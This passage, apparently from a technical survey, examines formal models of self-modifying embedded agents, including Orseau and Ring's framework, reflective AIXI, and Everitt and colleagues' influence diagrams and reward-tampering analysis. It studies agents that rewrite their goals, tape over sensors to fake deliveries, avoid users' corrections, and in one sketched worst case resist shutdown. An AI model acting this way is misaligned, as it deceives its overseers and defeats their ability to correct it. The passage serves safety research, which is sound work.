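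The agent's boundary soon becomes unclear. The heart could drift away from the original square, and cells that began as surroundings could become part of its defences. If the utility function instead counted the live cells on the entire grid, there would be no particular region to call the agent after the start.

### The only choice is the initial program

The usual equations for an optimal agent take a maximum over actions at every step. Equation 8 instead takes a sum, weighted by how likely the environment is to produce each result, and maximises only over the initial program, π_1. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the process that writes this program, such as its programmers, exercises genuine choice. The environment computes everything after that point that looks like a decision.

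Programmers are also part of the environment. If we include them, the agent results from the world's initial conditions like everything else, and no one outside the world does any maximising. The definition is then best read as a standard for comparing possible initial programs. We can also ask which environments are likely to have produced a given agent, a question that does not arise if the agent exists from the first step. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) objects to the standard framework on similar grounds, since real agents do not appear ready-made.

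The utility function u is outside the agent, which matters for goal preservation because nothing that happens to the agent can change u. The policy π* need not represent u or the weights γ_t, and the lone block in an empty world represents nothing. Omohundro's book lover, whom an arsonist turns into a book burner, would be a sequence of policies that scores badly under u from some point on.

The definition of π* gives no way to check whether a particular program will keep pursuing u. The optimal agent could be said to preserve its goal by definition, since π* leads to at least as much expected utility as any other program of its length, but in a hostile environment even the optimal agent may achieve little. If an agent does contain its own utility function and may replace it, the model needs to represent that replacement separately.

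### What makes it the same agent

Orseau and Ring list the initial program, the utility function and the weights over time as things that might define an agent's identity, but they don't settle the question. Each gives a different answer about whether the parcel machine is still the same agent after the technician's visit. The new program descends causally from the old one, or at least occupies the same memory, but it may share none of the old code. If the designers still score it by deliveries, the utility function hasn't changed.

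We can calculate the value in equation 8 without identifying which later part of the environment is the agent, because u scores a sequence of memory contents whoever they belong to. We do have to identify the agent to determine whether it has survived or kept its goal, and copying makes this harder. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau asks how one could identify a single entity once a program has spread itself over many computers and robots.

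Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes a measure of degree. He starts from equation 8 but replaces policies with "mind-states", snapshots of a brain detailed enough to fix both its behaviour and its experience. He takes their probabilities from a universal prior like Legg's, and derives how much a mind in state a should care about the utility of state b. Up to constant factors, this weight is

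w(b | a) ≈ 2^(−K(b | a))

where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that computes b from a. He applies this to a teleporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it elsewhere. If the weight between the states before and after the trip is about as large as it would have been without the trip, teleporting is an acceptable way to travel. If it is close to zero by comparison, it amounts to suicide. The same test would apply to uploading a brain to a computer.

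The formula does not require a and b to belong to the same person, and Leuenberger uses it to argue about how much to value other people's lives. It therefore measures similarity and does not identify a single continuing agent. It also fits goal preservation badly, because a patch that reverses the sign of a utility function may take only a few bits to describe. The formula would then treat the reversed agent as almost the same as the original, even though it works for the opposite outcome. No algorithm computes K in general, so calculating actual weights would require approximations, which Leuenberger says remain to be found.

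### Does the framework assume too little?

Hibbard calls the framework elegant but does not think it can be the basis of a solution. Equation 8 needs numerical values for ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}), but Orseau and Ring provide no way to compute them. Legg's measure, by contrast, defines its probabilities through the mixture ξ. Hibbard attributes the lack of a method to the framework's generality, since it includes no assumptions about what the agent observes and therefore no data from which to learn ρ. Orseau and Ring concede that we greatly lack insight into ρ, that is, into the universe we live in.

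"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" suggests using a universal mixture biased by everything we know about the world. This makes equation 8 well defined, and Leuenberger's work shows that one can calculate with a version of it, at least up to constants. But the mixture doesn't help anyone choose a program, because scoring even one π_1 would require predicting how a physical world will run, damage and respond to it.

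Hibbard's alternative keeps actions and percepts, and has the agent learn a model of itself. An agent with limited resources cannot calculate what it would do with more, but it can look back at each earlier step, add up the discounted utility that followed, and rescale the sum so that short and long periods are comparable. It then learns to predict this rescaled sum from its history and its next action. If past increases in computing power led to higher utility, the agent will come to value such increases without simulating its improved self. The method is computable, unlike equation 8. But an agent has no record of its own destruction to learn from, so the method has the least evidence about the most serious changes.

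Wyeth and Hutter (2025) raise much the same doubt in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They grant that an agent consisting only of bits on the environment's tape seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but the assumptions are so few that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau had answered this kind of criticism in his interview. He said that the framework does cover stones, since a stone can be described as something that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output, and that this is accurate because the world does not separate agents from other things either. He replied "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" to the complaint that the framework is too hard to use.

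This defends the framework as a description, but Hibbard's objection is about using it, and Orseau and Ring partly agree with him. They write that for narrow AI, systems built for a limited task, the framework might be a step backward from Russell's definition, because embedding hides the interaction loop and makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. The locked cabinet example shows this difficulty. With actions and percepts, comparing two programs took a few lines of arithmetic. Equation 8 has no symbol for locking, so to compare them one would have to work out which later memory contents lead to a locked cabinet and how probable they are.

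Full embedding is not always needed, either. Orseau points out that an ordinary agent can predict that an anvil will crush its body if the body counts as part of the environment and only the brain lies outside it. He considers the traditional framework fairly safe where nothing can break, age or drug the brain. But software is easier to tamper with than brains, and he expects advanced AI systems to face huge numbers of attempts to modify them.

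### Universal agents that predict themselves

Later work on embedded agents has mostly reintroduced actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) informally describes an embedded agent as smaller than its environment and made of the same kind of parts. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) is closest to Orseau and Ring's model. Its environment can simulate any algorithm, and it runs the agent by carrying out each step of the agent's computation as a change in the environment's state. The paper still defines the agent's capabilities by the agent's inputs and outputs.

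Most other formal proposals modify AIXI to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, *Joint AIXI*, which applies one universal predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. AIXI itself predicts only percepts and takes its actions as given. This change creates a difficulty because a hypothesis can now gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts percepts badly.

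Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent learning in a trivial environment, where each percept repeats the last action. For some sequence of actions, Joint AIXI's probability for the correct next percept does not converge to 1. The universal predictor's probabilities sum to less than 1 because some of the programs behind it stop producing output. Rescaling them to sum to 1, however, lets the predictor eventually learn every deterministic environment in the class Wyeth and Hutter consider, whatever the actions. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open question.

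The negative result applies when an adversary chooses an uncomputable sequence of actions. Joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence, so the proof doesn't show that it would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, which leaves few guarantees about its own actions. They regard a version called reflective AIXI as an excellent solution to this problem. Its oracle answers questions about programs that may also consult the oracle, so the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself. Because reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, they find it unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement.

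Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the most extensive theory of this kind. Their basic object is a *universe* λ, a probability distribution over complete histories of actions and percepts. It contains the agent as well as its surroundings: λ(a | h) describes what the agent does after history h, and λ(e | ha) what happens next. The agent does not know which universe it is in, so it gives each one a weight w and predicts with the mixture

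ρ(e | ha) = Σ_λ w(λ | ha) λ(e | ha)

The weights depend on the action a, so the agent's own choice is evidence about the world. Suppose the parcel machine's conveyor belt has a separate controller that runs a copy of the machine's program. The machine considers two universes equally likely. In one, the machine and the controller always work, and parcels arrive with probability 0.6. In the other, both always idle and the belt stands still. If the machine chooses to work, it can rule out the second universe and expects a delivery with probability 0.6. An agent that kept its beliefs about itself and the belt separate would expect a delivery with probability 0.3. Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to show how copies of an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where standard game theory has them betray each other.

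If the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, including those about the agent's own actions. This condition is unusually hard to meet here because the true universe includes the agent's planning, which depends on its initial weights, so changing the weights also changes what the agent has to learn. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition with a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about programs that use that same predictor, but the resulting agents are not computable.

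This partly answers Hibbard's objection, since the prior over universes is now defined. It also restores a form of choice. As Meulemans and colleagues put it, the agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in, even if the true universe fixed those actions from the start. Orseau and Ring attribute this choice to the writer of π_1, whereas here it takes the form of the agent's uncertainty about its own policy.

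That uncertainty can make an agent keep a bad policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, there are beliefs under which exactly that policy is the agent's best response. Such an agent takes any departure from the policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with little reward, so it never departs from the policy and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

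Meulemans and colleagues treat the agent as part of the universe, but they explicitly set aside the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies its policy. Their theory therefore does not cover the exposure to modification that Orseau and Ring introduced. Citing Orseau and Ring, they list as one of the open problems how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision algorithm or goals and remain aligned with its previous version.

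## Drawing the policy as a separate node at each time step

An ordinary influence diagram has no node for the policy, so it cannot show that an action has replaced the agent's policy. Adding a single policy node creates a cycle, which influence diagrams do not allow, because the policy picks the action and the action changes the policy. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 picture of self-modification is a cycle of this kind. Giving each time step its own policy node removes the cycle, because the action at step 1 then changes the policy for step 2 without changing the policy that picked it.

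### Three steps of the parcel machine

Everitt and colleagues did not publish an unrolled version of their 2016 model, but one can build it from their equations. For three steps it has twelve nodes: a policy Π_t, an action A_t, a sensor reading E_t and a utility U_t for each step. As before, an action is a pair of a world action and the name of the next policy. Twenty arrows connect the nodes:

- Π_t → A_t at each step, because the policy in force picks the action (three arrows).
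- A_1 → Π_2 and A_2 → Π_3, because each action names the next policy (two arrows).
- A_t → E_t, A_t → U_t and E_t → U_t at each step, as in the ordinary diagram (nine arrows).
- From every earlier action and reading to each later action, because a policy takes the history as its input (six arrows).

There is no loop, since every arrow points forward in the order Π_1, A_1, Π_2, E_1, U_1, A_2, Π_3, E_2, U_2, A_3, E_3, U_3.

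Suppose the machine starts with policy S, which works once and selects the idling policy I. Then Π_1 = S gives A_1 = (work, I), which sets Π_2 to I. Every later action is (idle, I), and the expected sum of utilities is 0.6. If the machine starts with W, every action is (work, W) and the sum is 1.626, as in the three-step diagram without policy nodes.

In the ordinary diagram, a decision node has no function until someone supplies a policy as its function. This diagram instead makes the policy the value of a separate node, such as Π_2. The function of A_2 is then fixed, and it returns the action that the policy in Π_2 prescribes for the history so far.

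Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, published a graph much like this one, with a policy node at every step. It also has a node for the state of the environment, which the agent cannot observe directly. The next policy depends on three things:

π_{t+1} = C(π_t, s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state, and Everitt and Hutter call C a policy corruption function. The 2018 graph handles the Mars rover better than the 2016 model, in which the rover can hit the rock and keep its policy intact. In the 2018 graph, the rock is part of the state, and driving into it determines the rover's next policy.

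The next policy can also be random given these inputs. If a patch has a one in ten chance of making the parcel machine idle, applying it sets Π_2 to I with probability 0.1 and to W with probability 0.9. The 2016 model could not directly represent this risk.

In the graph, the realistic and ignorant measures differ in which policy nodes are set directly. For a realistic prediction, one sets only the current policy node to the policy under consideration and lets the arrows determine the later ones. An ignorant prediction requires setting all later nodes to that policy too, which cuts the arrows into them. Everitt and Hutter write these operations as do(π_t = π) and do(π_{t:∞} = π), where "do" marks a value imposed from outside.

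### Who chooses the second action?

Everitt and Hutter's graph is a causal graph with no decision or utility nodes. One difficulty in turning it into an influence diagram is that the agent has nothing left to choose at step 2, because Π_2 and the history determine A_2.

If A_2 is a circle, the arrow from Π_2 means that the program determines the action. Drawing A_2 as a square would turn that arrow into an information link, which the agent can disregard.

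One option is to accept this and keep all the actions as decisions of a single agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses such a diagram for an agent that plans as if it will control all its later actions, with a tilde over the later state to mark it as hypothetical. For the parcel machine, (work, I) at step 1 is then as good as (work, W), since the person solving the diagram can set A_2 and A_3 to "work" in either case. The diagram correctly describes how such an agent plans, but not what the machine will do.

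A second option is to make the later actions chance nodes governed by the policy nodes. This leaves one decision at the start, which is A_1 if the machine is already running or Π_1 if a designer is choosing its program. The version with Π_1 matches Orseau and Ring's view that only the writer of the initial program makes a genuine choice. Making Π_1 a square and adding utilities turns Everitt and Hutter's graph into this version. This option resembles the shortcut of fixing the later policies in advance, except that the first action affects which policies they are.

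The third option treats each step as a separate agent with its own utility. Everitt and colleagues used this approach in 2021 for an agent that foresees changes to its goal. The diagram then represents a game in which the first agent has to predict what its successors will do. If the parcel machine works once and swaps its utility function for one that rewards idling, the agents at steps 2 and 3 idle because that maximizes their new utility. The first agent still scores the future by deliveries and expects a score of 0.6.

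Chance nodes and separate agents both predict that the machine stops working. To use chance nodes, the modeller has to know what the later program does, while for separate agents it is enough to know the later machine's goal, provided that the machine pursues it well. If a fault makes the machine jam, the modeller can include the fault in a chance node. Treating the jammed machine as an agent would require inventing a utility function that makes jamming optimal, which would explain nothing.

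### Reward parameters at each step

The published influence diagrams that come closest to an unrolled self-modifying agent give time-indexed nodes to the agent's reward function rather than its policy. Everitt and colleagues introduced these in their 2019 paper on safety frameworks. An ordinary diagram of a Markov decision process has one unchanging reward function. But a physical machine computes that function and is itself a part of the world that the agent might alter. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a node Θ_t for the parameters of the reward function in force at step t. The reward is then

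R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the rest of the state. They describe this as splitting one state node into two. A policy node can be seen in the same way, as a part of the world's state that the modeller has chosen to show separately.

The 2021 paper on reward tampering adds a node for the user's intended reward function. The next Θ depends on the current Θ, the intended reward function, the state and the action, so the diagram covers both corrections by the user and changes by the agent.

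Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both rewards. The agent can also flip the sign of either reward by stepping on that reward's own square. An optimal standard learner makes both rewards positive and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

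The diagram shows why this is possible. The agent can earn reward by changing the world, along the intended path A_1 → S_2 → R_2, or by changing how the world is scored, along the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2.

The second path disappears if the agent scores every future state with its current reward function. The arrow into each later reward then comes from Θ_1 instead of Θ_2 or Θ_3, and the agent cannot change Θ_1 because its first action comes later. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function) and credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

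This doesn't settle who controls the later actions. If the first agent assumes that it does, no path leads from Θ_2 to any reward that it cares about. Such an agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the two special squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds. If each step has a separate agent, there is a longer path:

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3

Here A_2 belongs to the second agent, and R_3 is the reward that the first agent assigns to the third state. The first agent can now gain by controlling what its successor wants. In the grid, it avoids the user and the two squares and gathers rocks.

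The diagrams also show modification-independence as a set of missing arrows. Everitt and colleagues list three conditions:

- No arrow runs from a reward parameter to a state, so other people cannot react to the agent's goal.
- No arrow runs from the intended reward function to a state, so the user's corrections reveal nothing else about the world.
- A reward depends on the state at that step and on the function that scores it, but not on which function is in force at that step.

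Modification-independence is harder to see in the unrolled diagram of the parcel machine. An arrow from A_1 to E_1 shows that the action affects the sensor reading, but it doesn't show that only the world action within A_1 has this effect. Splitting A_1 into one node for the world action and another for the name of the next policy would make the assumption visible, because only the world action would have an arrow to E_1.

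### Testing for an incentive

Reading incentives off paths in this way has a formal basis. In their 2021 paper on agent incentives, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*. Let X be any node, d an alternative decision, and X_d the value that X would take under d. Leave everything else as it is under the agent's actual choice, give X the value X_d, and let this change spread to the utilities. For a decision without observations, the agent has the incentive if there is some d for which, under every optimal policy,

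E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total utility. So the agent has an incentive to control X if its influence on X, taken by itself, makes a difference to how well it does.

The graphical test is much simpler. In a diagram with one decision D, an incentive to control X is possible if and only if a path along the arrows leads from D through X to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for clicks predicted using a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path through the changed opinions.

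We apply the test to the policy node Π_2 by treating A_1 as the only decision and the later actions as chance nodes. The path A_1 → Π_2 → A_2 → U_2 passes the test. The parcel machine also meets the definition of having the incentive. Its best first action is (work, W), with an expected total of 1.626. If we keep that action but set Π_2 to I, the value it would have under (work, I), the total falls to 0.6.

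The graph alone could not have established this. If we replace I with a policy W′ that works forever and has a different name from W, all twenty arrows remain, but it no longer matters which policy the machine selects, so there is no incentive to control Π_2. An arrow from X to Y only means that Y may depend on X, since the function at Y can ignore its input. If there is no path from X to Y, X can't influence Y, whatever the functions are. The test therefore either proves that an incentive is absent or leaves the question open. No test that uses only the graph can do better, because for every graph with such a path, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the incentive exists.

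A path also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or whether the agent would rather preserve the policy or replace it. In the 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues need their three conditions to conclude that an agent that foresees changes to its reward function can only want to preserve it. "Preserve" here means only that any policy that is optimal for the later reward function must also be optimal for the earlier one, so the function itself could still be rewritten.

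For diagrams with several decisions, that paper also uses the rule that if every path from a node to the utilities passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can only want to influence that node to make it more informative. In the parcel diagram with all three actions as decisions of one agent, every path from Π_2 to a utility passes through A_2. The machine already knows which policy it selected, so Π_2 gives it no new information, and it has no reason to control its next policy. With the same arrows but A_2 as a chance node, the incentive to control Π_2 was possible, so the result depends on whether the modeller treats A_2 as a decision or a chance node.

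An agent's incentive to make a node more informative can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to an agent that learns the intended reward function from data the user provides. The agent has no reason to falsify the data, but it might forcefully interrogate the user to get more.

### Nodes for the rules themselves

Experiments can test whether A_2 is a decision. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would switch to another policy if their actions had different effects. It represents this with a *mechanised causal graph*, in which every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, that determines how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule.

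In the example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right but slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the probability of cheese on the right drops to 0.1 and the mouse can learn this, its best rule is to go left. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. Another runs from the mechanism for slipping to the decision rule, because a mouse that usually slips should choose the side where the cheese is less likely to be.

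A further experiment distinguishes goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in how it slips, because it cares about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The same kind of experiment works for the parcel machine at step 2. Suppose an engineer rewires the plant so that idling delivers parcels and working does not, and any system that can adapt has time to do so. A machine that just runs program W keeps working, so A_2 is not a decision and belongs in a circle. A program that recalculates the best action from its utility function and an updated model of the plant switches to idling, so here A_2 is a decision. Kenton and colleagues conclude in the same way that a trained policy is generally not an agent once its parameters are frozen, although the training process that produced it is. *Reward hacking from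 a causal perspective* draws an arrow from one mechanism to another if retraining the system after a change to the first would change the second.

The path test can give the wrong result if the wrong parts of a system are treated as agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. If only the critic is drawn as an agent, the test finds no incentive to influence the state or the reward, although the system as a whole acts to influence both. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent test does not apply to it.

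Kenton and colleagues also found that the test can fail even when it is applied to the right agent. Designers might train the recommender's model of the user on past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommended posts, the model's predictions would change, and so would the policy trained on them. The system then adapts to how its posts change people's opinions, even though the ordinary diagram has no path through those opinions. They conclude that the test is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes.

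A decision-rule node in a mechanised graph looks much like Π_2, but nothing that happens during an episode can change it. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows only between ordinary variables, between mechanisms, and from a mechanism to its own variable. This rules out an arrow from A_1 to the decision rule of A_2, and their discovery algorithm returns an error if it finds one. A model of a machine that overwrites its program therefore has to represent the program as an ordinary variable like Π_2. The mechanism of A_2 is then the fixed rule "run the program in Π_2".

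Cycles can occur between mechanisms because each player's rule may depend on the other's. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) describes the same construction for games and credits it to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Hammond and colleagues. These cycles concern how players adapt to one another before a game starts, so they don't represent a program that changes while it runs.

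In 2021, Langlois and Everitt placed a policy node in the influence diagram itself for agents whose actions a human can override. Kenton and colleagues redrew the diagram without the policy node, because an arrow from the override to the policy could wrongly suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use policy nodes in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* to compare learning algorithms in this setting. For one version of SARSA, they add a second policy node, Π′, to show that the algorithm optimises its actions separately rather than jointly. Π′ looks like Π_2 but does not represent a program that the agent has installed.

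### Does a decision node put the agent outside the world?

Policy nodes include the agent's program in the diagram, but the choice at a decision node still comes from outside the diagram. In a real machine, the same physical laws that govern the chute also produce A_1. Drawing A_1 as a square decision node therefore seems to place the agent outside the world again.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their framework assumes an agent can "freely select" its actions. They considered this reasonable because humans, animals and robots are all essentially free to choose actions towards their objectives. Their 2019 predictive test for agency, which follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, justifies the assumption differently. On this view, drawing an action as a square is a modelling choice and does not imply that the action has no physical cause.

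Kenton and colleagues offer a stronger reply. Every node in a mechanised graph, including the decisions, has a function, and they use experiments to identify which nodes are decisions. They prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to any change in the mechanisms and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any way.

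This answers the objection for agents whose decision rules stay fixed while they act. It only partly answers it for an agent that rewrites itself, because the agent's actions still cannot affect the mechanisms. One can make the program an ordinary variable, but then some other rule has to run it, and the agent cannot affect that rule either. Orseau and Ring avoid this by letting the environment compute everything after the initial program.

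### What a fixed diagram leaves out

An unrolled diagram covers a fixed number of steps, and that number can change which action is best. Everitt and colleagues draw three steps to keep their diagrams readable and intend them to stand for many more. In the earlier example, the technician has a one in ten chance after each step of replacing the working program with one that idles. If the machine leaves the cabinet open, its expected total over three steps is 0.6 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.6561), or about 1.48. If it spends the first step locking the cabinet, its expected total is 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 1.03. Leaving the cabinet open is therefore better over three steps, but locking it is better over seven or more. Over an unlimited future, the expected totals are 5.4 for locking it and 3.16 for leaving it open.

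The set of variables is fixed as well. If the machine might build a second machine, the diagram needs nodes for the second machine's actions from the start, even if it is never built. Everitt and colleagues note that causal diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. The diagram can include every arrow that a rewrite might create, but each extra arrow makes the path test less useful, because the test can rule out an incentive only where a path is missing.

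Drawing arrows from the history also assumes that memory is reliable. A_3 receives the true values of A_1 and E_1, even if the machine's records of them have since changed. A policy that ignores these inputs can represent forgetting. To represent falsified records, one has to add memory nodes that the machine's actions can alter, and make later actions depend on those nodes instead of the history. Everitt and Hutter make related assumptions about time, actions and observations, and warn of subtle errors if the agent defines these differently from its designer.

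Orseau and Ring's model avoids the memory problem because each policy includes the agent's entire memory. But unrolling the model without further assumptions gives a diagram in which every policy node points to all later policy nodes and to every utility from that step on. The initial program therefore has a path to utility through each later policy, so the test cannot rule out an incentive to control any of them.

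Finally, the modeller has to decide in advance which nodes are decisions. Everitt and colleagues found it tricky to model systems that stop being agent-like, and the parcel machine's patch shows one reason why. Suppose the patch installs a program that plans with probability 0.9 and leaves the machine jammed with probability 0.1. A_2 is a decision only in the first case, but the diagram has to give it the same shape in both. A chance node can cover both cases if someone has already worked out what the planning program would do, but the diagram then no longer shows that program's incentives.

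## Three ways to value a future in which the policy may change

The value of an action to an agent that can rewrite itself depends on which utility function scores the later steps and which policy acts in them. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues defined three agents that differ on these two points. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent scores the whole future by its current utility function and assumes its current policy will not change. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but accounts for how its actions change its future policy.

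Suppose the agent is planning at step 1 and considers an action a at some step k, after history h. The action selects the next utility function u_{k+1} or the next policy π_{k+1}, and the percept e follows. The three values of the action are:

Hedonistic: Q_he^π(ha) = E[ u_{k+1}(hae) + γ V_he^π(hae) ]

Ignorant: Q_ig^π(ha) = E[ u_1(hae) + γ V_ig^π(hae) ]

Realistic: Q_re(ha) = E[ u_1(hae) + γ V_re^{π_{k+1}}(hae) ]

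As before, the value V of a history under a policy is the Q-value of the action that the policy picks there. An agent planning at a later step t uses u_t where these equations have u_1. The hedonistic and ignorant equations keep the same π at every step, so they use the ignorant measure, while the realistic equation switches to π_{k+1}. A fourth type of agent would score the future by later utility functions and also foresee later policies. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a variant of the hedonistic agent.

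### The parcel machine under each valuation

The parcel machine runs policy W, which works at every step, and can select W or the idling policy I for the next step. A realistic machine values (work, W) at 6 and (work, I) at 0.6, because it expects to work for one step and then idle if it selects I. An ignorant machine expects to go on working even after it has selected I, so it values (work, I) at 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, the same as (work, W). A hedonistic machine gives the same two values as the ignorant one, since selecting a policy does not change the utility function.

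The hedonistic valuation differs only if the machine can change its utility function. Let C be the function that returns 1 whatever happens. A machine with C has no preference between working and idling, so assume that it idles. The table gives the value of four initial policies, each of which would make the same choice at every step if it stayed in force:

| Choice at every step | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
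|---|---|---|---|
| Work and change nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Work and select policy I | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Work and select utility function C | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Idle and select utility function C | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The realistic column also gives the machine's actual performance, which Everitt and colleagues define as the u_1-utility expected when policies really do change as selected. They call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well by this standard. The hedonistic machine prefers C and, once it selects C, has no reason to work rather than idle. If it idles, it still values its future at 10 but delivers nothing.

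The ignorant machine would never plan to idle, because it correctly values idling at 0. Its only mistake concerns the policy it selects for later. Designers who assume that actions cannot affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could model self-modification accurately and still maximise the ignorant value.

### Why hedonistic agents rewrite their goals

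The first theorem about these agents says that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself the function C. Let π′ be a policy that selects C at every step and takes any world actions at all. The proof has three steps:

1. No utility function scores a step above 1, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
2. In the hedonistic equation, the function that an action selects also scores the step at which the agent takes that action. Because π′ always selects C, every step scores exactly 1.
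3. The value of π′ is therefore 1/(1 − γ), which no other policy can exceed after any history.

The proof shows that rewriting the goal is optimal, but not that keeping it is worse. Everitt and colleagues note in their 2021 paper on reward tampering that an agent gains nothing from the change if its original function already gives 1 in every situation. The parcel machine does gain, because under u_1 it expects at most 0.6 from a step. If it waits until the second step to select C, it values its future at 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6 instead of 10.

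The problem remains even when the agent predicts its later policies correctly. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for this variant. The agent can foresee that it will stop delivering parcels, but it scores those later steps with a function that ignores parcels.

In the worst case they describe, the agent afterwards cares only about surviving to keep its high utility, and people may find it hard to stop. In a more benign case, it does not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. In the formal model, the agent has no reason to defend itself, because C returns 1 for every history and nobody else can change the function. It would have a reason if shutdown ended its stream of utility, or if an operator could restore u_1.

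### Why ignorant agents are indifferent

The second theorem compares two policies, π and π̃, that respond to past world actions and percepts but not to the names in the history. They differ in one place only. After a history h both take the same world action, but π selects one successor and π̃ selects another. The theorem says that their ignorant values at h are equal:

1. The world action after h is the same, so by modification-independence the next percept has the same probabilities and the current step has the same expected utility.
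2. From the next step on, the ignorant valuation has π acting in one case and π̃ in the other. Neither selected successor enters the calculation.
3. The two policies agree after every longer history and do not react to names, so every possible future of world actions and percepts has the same probability under both.
4. The expected totals are therefore equal.

Everitt and colleagues exclude policies that react to names to simplify the statement. Without this condition, a policy could work until the name I appears in its history and then idle, so selecting I would have an ignorant value of only 0.6. But this policy isn't optimal by the ignorant standard either, since it could have kept working. For an optimal ignorant agent, all successors have the same value.

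Whether such an agent damages itself thus depends on how it breaks ties. It would do worse if damage came with a small benefit. The 2016 model cannot express this case because it lets the agent combine any world action with any successor. Suppose a motor setting raises the chance of a delivery in the current step to 0.65 but also overwrites the program with I. An ignorant machine values this setting at 0.65 + 5.4 = 6.05 and prefers it to normal work, but its actual performance is 0.65.

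### Changing the goal and changing the evidence

The chess agent from the 2016 paper can use a bug in its text interface to set its utility function to the constant 1. If it has the hedonistic value function and discovers the bug, it will do so.

With the realistic value function, the agent declines the rewrite. Its later self would get full utility from any move and so would win fewer games, and this would lower the expected utility under u_1. Hibbard reached a similar conclusion for agents that judge a rewrite by their present utility function.

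Neither result rules out the agent changing the program that runs the chessboard so that the program reports wins. The utility function stays the same but receives false input. For the parcel machine, suppose that taping over the sensor takes one step and makes the sensor report a delivery whenever the machine works. Under u_1, the machine expects 0 for that step and 1 for each later one, a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Even a realistic machine therefore prefers this to normal work, which is worth 6, although the real deliveries after taping are worth only 5.4.

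Writers name these two failures inconsistently. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues used "wireheading" only for subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and did not count it as self-modification. In their 2021 paper, they report that other writers use the word for tampering with the reward function, and they distinguish reward function tampering from tampering with the function's input.

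The 2021 paper illustrates input tampering with a grid in which an agent sees only four nearby tiles. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view by visiting a special tile. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. As one remedy, Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers adding the fake diamonds can still believe that there are no real ones on the tiles.

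### Naive and sophisticated planners

Economists studied planners who cannot count on their later selves long before anyone modelled self-modifying programs. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over time and may revise the plan at any date. The person weights each future date by how far away it is. As the date approaches, its weight relative to other dates can change, so the person may abandon a plan that was optimal earlier, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

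For example, suppose utility counts in full today, half as much tomorrow and 0.4 times as much the day after. On Monday, someone is deciding whether to take 6 units on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday. These are worth 3 and 4 on Monday, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday the same options are worth 6 and 5, so the person takes the 6 units.

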